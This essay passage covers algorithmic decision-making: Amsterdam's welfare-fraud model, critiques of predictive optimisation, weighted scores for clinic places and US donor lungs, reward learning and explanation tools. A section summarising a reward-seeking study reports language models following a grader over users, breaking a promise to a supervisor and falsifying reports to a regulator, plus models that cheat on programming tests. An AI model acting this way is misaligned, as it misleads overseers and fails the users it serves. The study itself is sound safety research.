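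The designers were unusually careful. They used a type of model whose workings people can inspect, gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, and left out gender, nationality and age. They then tested it on about a year of recent applications, without affecting the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended heavily on the choice of measure.

| Share wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
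|---|---|---|
| Out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Out of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but among applicants the model flagged, the Dutch ones were more likely to be innocent. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly investigated, because it wanted to spread that burden evenly. That choice is defensible, but the city could not have derived it from the data.

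To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training, and the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also come back in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. In November the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to contain "enormous bias".

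Some of this was mismeasurement the city could have fixed. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this probably led the city to set the threshold too low, which would have been easy to change. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though with so few applications some of it may have been chance. The project's staff wanted another year to work on it. The system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now marks it as out of use but still lists as an advantage that it can pick out applications better than staff.

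Another year would not have satisfied everyone. A committee of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city in 2022 to drop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. He thought the city was looking for the wrong people, so even a perfect detector of faulty applications would not have met his objection.

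### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues believe that failures like these are typical. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples and studied eight especially consequential ones, including ImpactPro and COMPAS, which American courts use to help decide whom to release before trial. They make seven objections to such systems.

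To separate the objections about accuracy from the rest, imagine a system that is never wrong about its target.

| Objection | Example | If prediction were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra tuition won't keep her | Remains |
| The target is not what people care about | Courts care about crime, but the software predicts arrests | Remains |
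| The training data do not match the people being judged | A risk tool was used in places with less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data | Disappears |
| Human lives are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had 137 | Disappears |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly rated more Black defendants as high risk | Disappears in part |
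| People cannot contest decisions | The Dutch state wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud | Disappears in part |
| People adapt to the system | Defendants can give COMPAS's questionnaire the answers it rewards | Disappears in part |

The objection about unequal errors rests partly on a theorem. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both can't also give them equal rates of false alarms. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that the conflict disappears when there are no errors. But perfect prediction wouldn't change whatever made the groups different. If poor defendants miss court because they can't get time off work, a perfect forecast would only identify them all. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reminding defendants of their court dates made them more likely to turn up, and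 nobody will find that option by predicting who will miss court.

Perfect prediction would also have spared the Dutch parents, but people may want to contest the rule itself as well as its application to them. Faked answers would not change a perfect prediction, but decisions based on it could still reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a proposal for allocating kidneys in the United States would have given priority to patients whom a transplant would help to live longest. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, which gave people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of themselves. Perfect forecasts of survival would, if anything, have strengthened that incentive.

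Defenders of prediction can answer that it is enough for some decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues criticise at length, say a forecast is all you need to decide whether to take an umbrella, because carrying one has no effect on the weather. They think many policy problems are similar, such as deciding who should get hip and knee replacements. Patients who die within a year of surgery go through a painful recovery for little benefit. Replacing the riskiest 10% of patients with lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

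Wang and colleagues reply that this means nearly four mistaken postponements for each futile operation avoided. A perfectly accurate forecast would remove that objection. They also object that the proposal treats all patients with the same risk of death as if they would benefit equally, although some recover faster than others and some would accept a high risk for a chance to walk without pain. Even if we knew exactly who would die within the year, we would not know which of the survivors should have the operation.

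The distinction between predicting an outcome and changing it has since attracted wider interest. All four authors joined a much larger group to write *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimisation is presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it. Their objection doesn't extend to a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday, since little depends on it. They also base their argument on developers' own promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, not on a theory of legitimacy. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they replace the phrase "presumptively illegitimate" with the claim that predictive optimisation fails on its own terms.

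They chose the eight systems for being consequential, so the sample can't show how often such systems fail, and they describe much of the evidence as partial or circumstantial. Their stronger argument is that the flaws come from steps every such system involves, like choosing a target and collecting past data.

A defender of optimisation could accept most of this but conclude that we should optimise something else. The objections that would remain even if predictions were perfect are objections to maximising the wrong thing, so the remedy might be to estimate how much each person would benefit from a decision and maximise that. Wang and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle, but reply that it takes experiments and sometimes years of waiting for results, and that a system built this way loses the speed and low cost that made it attractive. That seems right as a criticism of what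 companies sell, but it is not an objection to a hospital that is willing to run the experiments and wait.

### Are people any better?

The usual reply to these criticisms is that somebody has to make the decision, and that people rely on worse proxies without saying so. When Amsterdam tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A caseworker may judge applicants by their manner or handwriting without knowing it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked the Pulitzer Center reporters why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, given that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

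The American hospital's doctors offer some support for this. They had the final say over enrolment for most patients and could see that some were sicker than their scores suggested. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%. So the doctors corrected only a little of the bias, much less than a different target would have.

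A written objective is also easier to criticise and repair than a thousand doctors' hunches. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem because the algorithm had an explicit target, and they could try another target in the same system. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that writing a rule down can make discrimination more visible.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that this reply compares the wrong things. Lenders, employers and welfare offices rarely leave important decisions to one person's instincts. They use rules, records, reasons and appeals because individual judgement is unreliable. On this view, people's inscrutability does not excuse an inscrutable algorithm, because it is why institutions ask people to give reasons.

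There are also more than two options. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, across a range of tasks, simple formulas that people can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. Where nobody can predict success well, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the selection model, choosing a patient who scores 3 over one who scores 2 is right 69% of the time, while a lottery between them would be right half the time. A clinic might accept that loss of accuracy in order to treat similar patients alike.

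The reply about human proxies is a good argument against going back to human judgement by default. If the clinic has to fill its places on Monday and can only choose between a program that uses bills and a director who favours patients she likes, the program may well be better. But this would only justify preferring one bad method to another, and the clinic would still have to look for a better target afterwards.

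Amsterdam chose to go back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this troubling, because the old process had its own biases and returning to it was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare system, but has postponed it several times.

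## Can more metrics, or an objective learned from people, close the gap?

A clinic can try to improve its target in two ways. It can score patients on several measures, so that one may cover what another leaves out. Or it can train a program to learn what people care about, instead of writing the objective itself.

### Scoring patients on need and benefit

The clinic's staff have already tried adding some months to a patient's score for each uncontrolled condition. The same idea can be written as a weighted average of need (uncontrolled conditions) and benefit (healthy months gained):

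score = *w* × need + (1 − *w*) × benefit

The weight *w* now runs from 0, where only benefit counts, to 1, where only need counts.

| Weight *w* | A | B | C | D | Who gets the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | B and D |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | B and D |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 | C and D |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | C and D |

A scores lower than D on both measures, with two conditions against three and one month against five, so A ranks below D at every weight. D always gets a place, but A never does, because A also scores lower than C on both measures. The clinic can establish this without deciding how need compares with benefit. This result matters because A was the first choice on predicted cost.

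The other place depends on the weight. C has three more uncontrolled conditions than B, and B would gain four more months than C, so C outscores B when 3*w* > 4(1 − *w*), or *w* > 4/7. At *w* = 4/7 they tie, which is the same tie the staff met before, at one and a third healthy months per condition. The clinic can't tell from the patients' records which side of it to choose.

Weights have meaning only once the units are fixed. This applies even to setting *w* at 1/2, which may seem fair because it weights the two measures equally. With benefit in months, B gets the place. If the clinic recorded benefit in years instead, the tipping point would fall from 4/7 to 1/10, and C would get the place with the same weights.

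A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With equal weights, C then beats B by 0.6 to 0.5. Now suppose a fifth person applies, who has no uncontrolled conditions and would gain one month. This person has no chance of a place, but including them extends the need scale downwards. B now beats C by 0.625 to 0.6, and C loses her place.

### Writing a value as a constraint

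The clinic could try to avoid weights by maximising benefit and making need a constraint. But optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints, as Laufer and colleagues put it. Their example is a property developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a new building.

To put invented figures on it, suppose the building has 100 flats. An ordinary flat earns £1,000 a month in profit, a rent-stabilised one earns £400, and the city requires at least 20 of the second kind. If the developer builds *s* rent-stabilised flats, the monthly profit in pounds is:

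1,000(100 − *s*) + 400*s* = 100,000 − 600*s*

Each extra rent-stabilised flat costs the developer £600 a month, so the optimum is exactly the 20 flats the city requires, and it would rise to 30 if the city required 30. Economists call the £600 the constraint's shadow price, which is the profit the developer loses when the city requires one more flat. The developer need not be cynical to stop at 20, because the model assigns the twenty-first affordable flat a cost but no value, even if the city made the rule because it thinks affordable flats are valuable.

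The same thing happens if the clinic maximises healthy months but must choose two patients with at least five uncontrolled conditions between them. The best permitted pair is B and C, who have exactly five.

Under this rule, D loses the place they had at every weight. No weight would have selected B and C, because their combined score beats that of C and D only if *w* is below 1/3, and beats that of B and D only if *w* is above 3/4. Yet no other pair does better on both measures, so B and C aren't an obviously bad choice. Choosing a constraint instead of a weight therefore affects who gets help, whatever number the clinic then sets for it.

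Laufer and colleagues give the example of a city choosing how to provide public transport. It can hire private bus companies that maximise profit, subject to providing some minimum service in poor neighbourhoods, or set up an agency that maximises access to transport within a budget. Both plans include access and financial discipline, but they can lead to vastly different levels of service.

Making everything an objective doesn't work either. A car company that maximised safety, for example, would keep its cars parked. Some values also seem to call for a constraint. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that an AI system's breach of someone's privacy should not become acceptable because the answer was helpful. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness would outweigh any breach. A clinic that cares about need, however, has good reason to put it in the objective,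 because C's fourth uncontrolled condition matters as well as her first. The clinic then has to choose a weight for need.

### The American score for donor lungs

The United States allocates donor lungs with a weighted score. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for matching organs to patients, used to sort lung patients into 36 classes, largely by distance and blood type, and rank them within each class. Under that system, a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor with an identical blood type came ahead of a far sicker patient 251 nautical miles away whose blood type was compatible but not identical (Miller and Alcorn, 2021, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). In March 2023 the network replaced the classes with a score out of 100, which each patient receives for each offer of lungs.

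| Part of the score | Points from 2023 | Points from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.17 |
| Being under 18 (20 of the original points) or having donated an organ (5) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 | 15 |

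The network's lung committee chose the original weights in several stages. Analysts calculated the weights implied by the old rules and found that, for adult donors, 81% of the effective score came from proximity and only 10% from medical priority. The network also invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the factors in pairs, and 196 people took part. They favoured children, survival before and after a transplant, and patients who are hard to match. Efficiency ranked low, except among people connected with the organisations that collect organs.

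The committee then asked for simulations of four sets of weights and, after seeing the results, commissioned six more. Meanwhile, it had extended the measure of survival after a transplant from one year to five, partly because people in the ranking exercise had said that one year was too short. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used optimisation to map the trade-offs and found, for example, that raising the weight given to being a child above 30% would not benefit children further.

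In the second round, all six sets of weights led to significantly fewer deaths on the waiting list than the old rules. The case for replacing the old rules was therefore like the case for giving D a place, since it held at every weight the committee tried. Choosing among the six was more like choosing between B and C. The committee chose one that counted survival before and after a transplant equally. It used simulations to estimate the probable effects of each set, but Miller and Alcorn are clear that the committee had to decide how much importance each factor deserved.

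The weights soon changed for a different reason. Staff who place organs sometimes offer them to patients out of the ranked order, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found that this had become more common since the new score was introduced. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the board used an emergency procedure in November 2025 to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally, hoping that shorter journeys would make the ranking easier to follow. HRSA has confirmed that the new weights are in effect, and the network's monitoring plan uses 7 May 2026 as its start date. The new weights lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently.

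The board raised the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and also replaced the scale that turns miles into points. Under the old formulas, a patient in a hospital 200 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.5 points more for efficiency than one 1,000 miles away. Under the new formula, the difference is about 9.2 points. The advantage of being nearer therefore grew about sixfold over that distance, although the weight rose only by half. As with the clinic's months and years, anyone who looked only at the weights would miss most of the change.

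The board was trying to get people to follow the ranking. It didn't say that saving the sickest patients had become less important. Many people who work with lung patients think it chose the wrong method. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected in writing to the treatment of the lung committee's unanimous recommendations. Commenters on OPTN's web page about the change say the committee opposed it and wanted the network to enforce the existing rules. They also say early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme add that hospitals can already decline lungs from far away, so the new weights mainly hurt patients whose hospitals are willing to travel.

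In July 2025, HRSA had the network pause all new work on similar scores for other organs until the network had made real progress on out-of-order offers (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). In a later memo, HRSA (2025) asked how the network would monitor the next organ to change over, such as hearts. The pause was still in place in January 2026 (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026).

### Options on a par

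A single score relates any two patients in one of three ways: the first is ahead, the second is ahead, or they are tied. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that values can be related in a fourth way. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out her argument and applies it to optimisation. The argument concerns someone who has tasted an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and is choosing between them on taste alone.

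1. The pie is neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is tastier than the pie without it.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not tastier than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet, which step 3 denies.
5. So the pie is not tastier than the sorbet, less tasty than it, or equally tasty.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang concludes that the pie and the sorbet are "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

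One could accept all five steps and say instead that the two can't be compared at all. The lack of a common unit isn't enough to show this. As Goodman says, no unit measures the enjoyment people get from television and from falling in love, but most people can still say which is better. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) gives a further argument for comparability. Mozart was clearly a better artist than some hopeless sculptor, so those two are comparable. Now suppose a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, runs from the hopeless one to Michelangelo. If a tiny improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Critics reply that this resembles the ancient argument that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, which leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

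Suppose that B and C are on a par. The clinic's staff know everything relevant about both and think that neither has the better claim. B's forecast then improves by a week, and the staff still don't favour B. No single score can represent this. At *w* = 4/7, for example, B and C both score 22/7, so the extra week would put B ahead.

Some philosophers think that in cases like this one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the person choosing just doesn't know which. Chang answers that people who have tasted both desserts are the authority on which tastes better to them. This is fairly persuasive about desserts, though people sometimes misjudge their own tastes. It is less persuasive about the clinic, because nobody has that kind of authority over whether B or C has the stronger claim, and the staff may just not have worked it out.

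John Broome has argued that the cases are vague. A man with thinning hair may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and perhaps the sorbet is neither definitely tastier than the pie nor definitely not. Step 1 would then fail, because it wouldn't be definitely true that neither is tastier. Chang replies that the two kinds of case feel different when we settle them. If we have to count the man as bald or not bald, we can toss a coin and have nothing left to wonder about. But when someone tosses a coin to choose between two careers, it still seems to be an open question whether the choice was right. Broome's defenders can say that this is because careers matter more than the boundaries of baldness.

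These disputes affect whether there is a right weight for the clinic to look for. If the staff are just ignorant, a single correct *w* may exist, though it isn't in the data. If B and C are on a par, or if "stronger claim" is vague, there may be a range of acceptable weights, none of them uniquely correct. The clinic could build that range into its program by ranking one patient above another only when every acceptable weight puts them in that order. If the acceptable weights run from 0.5 to 0.65, this puts D first and A last, and leaves B and C unranked. They stay unranked if B gains an extra week, as Chang's argument requires. A calculation can therefore allow for parity, provided it doesn't rely on a single scale.

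Goodman draws the stronger conclusion that only people can resolve such choices. On Chang's view, when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, people can create a new reason by committing to an option. A program can't do this for the clinic, but if B and C are on a par, its choice of B is still permissible. However, a printout with 3.5 next to B and 3 next to C could make the staff think B had been shown to be better, when the program only applied a weight that they could reasonably have set differently.

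Chang was writing about one person choosing for herself. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) applies the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power. The clinic's staff may commit themselves to putting benefit before need, but C, who loses her place, has made no such commitment.

### Learning the objective from people

If writing down an objective is difficult, perhaps a program can learn one from people. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, begins with King Midas, who asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold. The genie does exactly what he specified, and Midas loses his food, water and daughter. A genie who had watched Midas for a week would have seen him eat, drink and talk to his daughter, and might have realised that he didn't want everything he touched to turn to gold.

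The method closest to watching Midas is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from people's choices to an objective that would explain them. People make mistakes, so a common version assumes they choose better options more often, but not always. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e*ᵁ, where *U* is its utility to the person and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a nurse picks patients like B over patients like C 73 times out of 100. The program infers that B's utility is higher by about 1, because *e* ÷ (*e* + 1) is about 0.73. With enough choices between different patients, it can estimate the weight she gives to need.

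This allows for random mistakes but not for consistent ones. If the nurse picks B because B's family rings every morning, the program will treat whatever sets B apart in the data as something she values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is general. The same choices fit a nurse who wants to help B and is good at it, and a nurse who wants to help C and always gets it wrong. Choices alone can't rule out the second explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably do so either. We reject the second explanation because we already have views about what nurses want and how competent they are.

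The lung network's own analysis shows how far an inferred objective can be from what people would endorse. It found that the old rules in effect gave proximity eight times as much weight as medical priority, because they sorted patients by distance first. Hardly anyone in the ranking exercise thought proximity deserved that much weight.

A defender of the method can reply that a good program would treat behaviour only as evidence of what people value. Stuart Russell has proposed building systems that remain uncertain about human preferences and ask people when that uncertainty matters. If the clinic's program had narrowed *w* to between 0.4 and 0.7, it could give D a place and ask the staff about the other place. That would be an improvement on a program that takes its objective as final.

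But asking people helps only if they have an answer. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a norm, which more data can reduce, from cases where people haven't yet settled on a norm. They argue that in those cases people have to create the norm by deliberating, and a program can't learn it by observation. The clinic's staff had no settled view about newcomers and long waits until they saw C passed over every year, so if a program had asked them in the first year, they would have been guessing.

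Companies that build chatbots rely more on ratings. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. This has an advantage over written objectives, because people can often recognise a good answer even when they couldn't have said in advance what would make it good.

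The score loses the raters' reasons, though. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rater may prefer an answer because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or simply shorter, but the data record only the preference. Fluent and reassuring answers can therefore score well even when they are false. The score also only predicts what raters would say, which is itself only a guide to which answers are good. Improving the prediction doesn't make that guide more reliable, just as a better forecast of costs still left sick patients out of the American care programmes.

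Averaging causes a further problem when raters disagree for good reasons. Suppose half the clinic's staff would set *w* at 0.2 and the other half at 0.9. The average is 0.55, just below 4/7, so the place goes to B. Nobody on the staff would set *w* at 0.55, and half would have chosen C without hesitation. Zhou and colleagues note that such disagreement may come from expertise or from a real conflict of values, and that treating it as noise throws away information the system needs.

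Developers can also train a system on written principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and a model then judges which answers fit the list best. This comes closer to starting from a value, because developers can write down what matters, and the public can read the principles and object. But principles need interpreting. "Help the neediest patients" and "use places where they will do the most good" are both sensible, but together they don't settle the choice between B and C. A model has to resolve such conflicts during training, and its judgement about the principle, which may be wrong, shapes the system.

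A designer can learn more about what people want from any of the three methods than by guessing, but none of them shows that people are right to want it. If the nurse, the raters and the people who wrote the principles all underestimate the pain of some illness, a program that learns from them perfectly will underestimate it too. Still, people's considered judgements are among the best evidence we have about what is worth pursuing, so a learned objective may well be a better proxy than a hospital's bills.

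### Pursuing the score

A system trained on a score may also learn to pursue something other than what the score was meant to reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The program learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

A language model could similarly learn to aim for reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do what users want. The researchers therefore needed cases in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users want.

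They created the conflict with fictional documents. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of computer code while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured:

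grader gap = how often the style appears when the grader wants it and users don't − how often it appears when users want it and the grader doesn't

A model that follows the grader will have a large positive gap. The reversal is essential because a model told only that graders like some style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users. The team left the grader's preference out of the task itself because models sometimes recognise such statements as a test and give the answer they expect the testers to want.

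The team mainly studied o3, an older OpenAI model. They tested four versions saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The tests used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew from the early versions to the late ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. The model had become more responsive to graders in particular, though the increase was small or uncertain on some sets of tasks.

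Quotation marks don't matter much, so the team repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped them. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of breaking the promise:

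| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

To check the method, the team trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the training hadn't fully worked. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models from Redwood Research, another safety group, whose training had led them to cheat on programming tests. The average grader gap on a coding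 style rose from 33 points to 86 for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for the other. This matched Redwood's impression that the second model had learned to cheat less strongly.

These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training on documents may have changed the models in ways nobody noticed. The team considered whether late versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this didn't explain the increase. The study also didn't test a grader built from human ratings. Training would still push a model to maximise that grader's score, so the same thing could plausibly happen, but that needs its own experiment. Newer models show signs of related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

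A defender of learned objectives can point out that when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, the late version of o3 kept its promise nine times out of ten, more often than the early version did. On this view, developers should build graders that reward the right things, and a model that follows its grader will then behave well. This is good advice within limits, and it may be enough for tasks that a grader can check completely.

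It is less reassuring for tasks that the grader judges badly or doesn't see. A model that keeps promises because the grader rewards it has no such reason to keep them elsewhere, and its test results will look the same as those of a model that would keep them anyway. Penalising it for the promises it breaks may only teach it more about what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues therefore want companies to look for reward-seeking during training, by changing what a model has learned about the grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

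## Can an automated system give reasons for its decisions?

When a bank's software refuses a loan, the applicant will usually want to know why. The software may be a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can read as reasons. Computer scientists have built tools that estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a decision after it has been made. A language model can also write out reasons in ordinary English.

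### What an explanation tool delivers

Tajouri and colleagues work through an example using SHAP, one of the leading tools. A model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, from 0 to 1, and the bank refuses anyone above a threshold. This applicant earns €900 a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice recently. SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds or subtracts an amount for each of these facts:

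0.4 (average) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The bank refuses her. (Tajouri and colleagues call the 0.4 a "base approval score", but since a high total leads to refusal, it must be an average risk.)

The method behind these amounts comes from game theory. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates it with a shared taxi. Alice would pay $10 alone, and Bob, who has a worse passenger rating, would pay $15. They would pay $20 together. If Alice books first, Bob adds $10 to the fare, and if Bob books first, Alice adds $5. Alice's share is the average of what she adds in the two cases, (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = $7.50, and Bob's is (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = $12.50. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the passengers and the model's output as the fare.

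The shares always add up to the total, but they can mislead people about how to change it. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the predicted risk of anyone who has both a low income and recent defaults, and adds nothing for either on its own. If the baseline is someone who has neither, the method gives each fact a share of 0.25. An applicant with both might conclude that a higher income would cut her predicted risk by 0.25, when it would cut it by 0.5.

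Another leading tool, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one applicant. Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The formula that fits Steve's refusal won't generally fit Stacey's, so they regard it as a rationalisation of the refusal rather than an account of how the model works.

Even a perfectly accurate breakdown would not answer the applicant's main questions. It would tell her that her defaults added 0.3, but not why the bank should give them that much weight or why 0.8 is too high. A bank with a threshold of 0.85 would approve her loan on the same breakdown. Tajouri and colleagues suggest a more helpful message, which tells an applicant that she would get the loan if she earned €100 more a month. This is useful, but a bank could tell applicants just as precisely how to satisfy an absurd rule.

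They also imagine an applicant who replies that his defaults came from a short illness and that he has paid every debt on time since. The bank admits that its rule may not fit his case and offers to look again. He has offered a reason, and the bank has responded to it. SHAP can't respond to his reason, because it reports how the defaults affected the model's output, and the illness was not among the model's inputs.

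### Good reasons without an explanation

Babic and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking for explanations of complex models and ask for justifications instead. Explanation tools are meant to identify what actually produced a decision, the equivalent of a motivating reason, but they usually fail. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can give without knowing how the model works. On this view, a model that is reliable and justifiable deserves trust even if nobody understands it.

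Their main analogy is with appeal courts. An American appeal judge checks the trial judge's stated reasons for legal errors. She doesn't try to find out what really motivated the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. If the stated reasons are sound, the decision stands.

They also argue that understanding a system isn't enough reason to trust it. A simple, open formula for allocating organs might weigh all the right factors but also reduce a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this formula perfectly, and understanding it would make them trust it less.

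This part of the argument seems right, but it is harder to show that a justification never needs an explanation. In Babic and colleagues' own example, an algorithm ranks patients in a queue for kidneys. Fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm gives the white patients the first fifty places. Tom, who is Black, is 57th and demands a justification. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what it could be, though they suggest that someone might defend the result if a fair lottery had produced it.

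This defence depends on an explanation, because whether there was a fair lottery is a fact about how the decision was made. That explanation would also be very implausible, since the chance of a fair lottery putting all fifty white patients first is about 1 in 100 billion billion billion.

Two of their other examples support the same conclusion. They accept that an appeal court would want to know whether the trial judge had taken a bribe, but treat this as an extreme exception. They also describe a hospital that treats the sickest patients first, notices that most of them are white, and switches halfway through to treating the poorest. The final list may look balanced, but the switch still needs defending, and nobody could tell from the list that it had happened.

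Babic and colleagues allow for this, because they think a justification can appeal to the process, the outcome or both. Their disagreement with defenders of explanation is therefore narrower than it first appears. Tom needs to know which rule the hospital followed and whether it followed the same rule for everyone, but not what each number in the network does.

They also doubt that machines should write the justifications. A model can learn which principles most people accept, but the majority may be wrong, as majorities have been about slavery. They argue that no set of facts can determine which ethical principle should take priority, so people should make that judgement, "at least at present".

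This is a good argument against treating a model's verdict as final, but a weaker one against letting a model write the first draft. Philosophers can't observe moral facts either. They produce arguments that other people then assess, and people can assess a model's arguments in the same way.

### A second model that argues the case

Muralidharan and colleagues, who hold that a medical decision should be justifiable to the patient, have proposed a system of this kind. (Savulescu belongs to both groups.) One model makes a recommendation, and nobody needs to know how it reached it. A second model, trained on medicine, moral philosophy and other relevant subjects, then argues that the recommendation is correct, without trying to describe how the first model worked.

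Suppose Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would also ruin his appetite and blister his mouth. Sharing food is central to Dave's culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy that. His doctor, Susan, is inclined to recommend chemotherapy, because most patients accept these side effects in return for more time. The first model recommends palliative care instead, based partly on Dave's ethnicity.

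An explanation tool would report the ethnicity, and Dave might reasonably reject the advice as prejudiced. The second model would report what chemotherapy would do to his meals, which is why palliative care is right for him. Susan knew about Dave's background but had overlooked its importance, and now she can ask him about it. Here the justification is much more useful than the explanation.

The second model's argument is not much evidence that the first model's recommendation is right, because the second model would have produced an argument for any recommendation. If the first had recommended chemotherapy, the second would have produced an argument for that, and "a few more years of life" is persuasive too.

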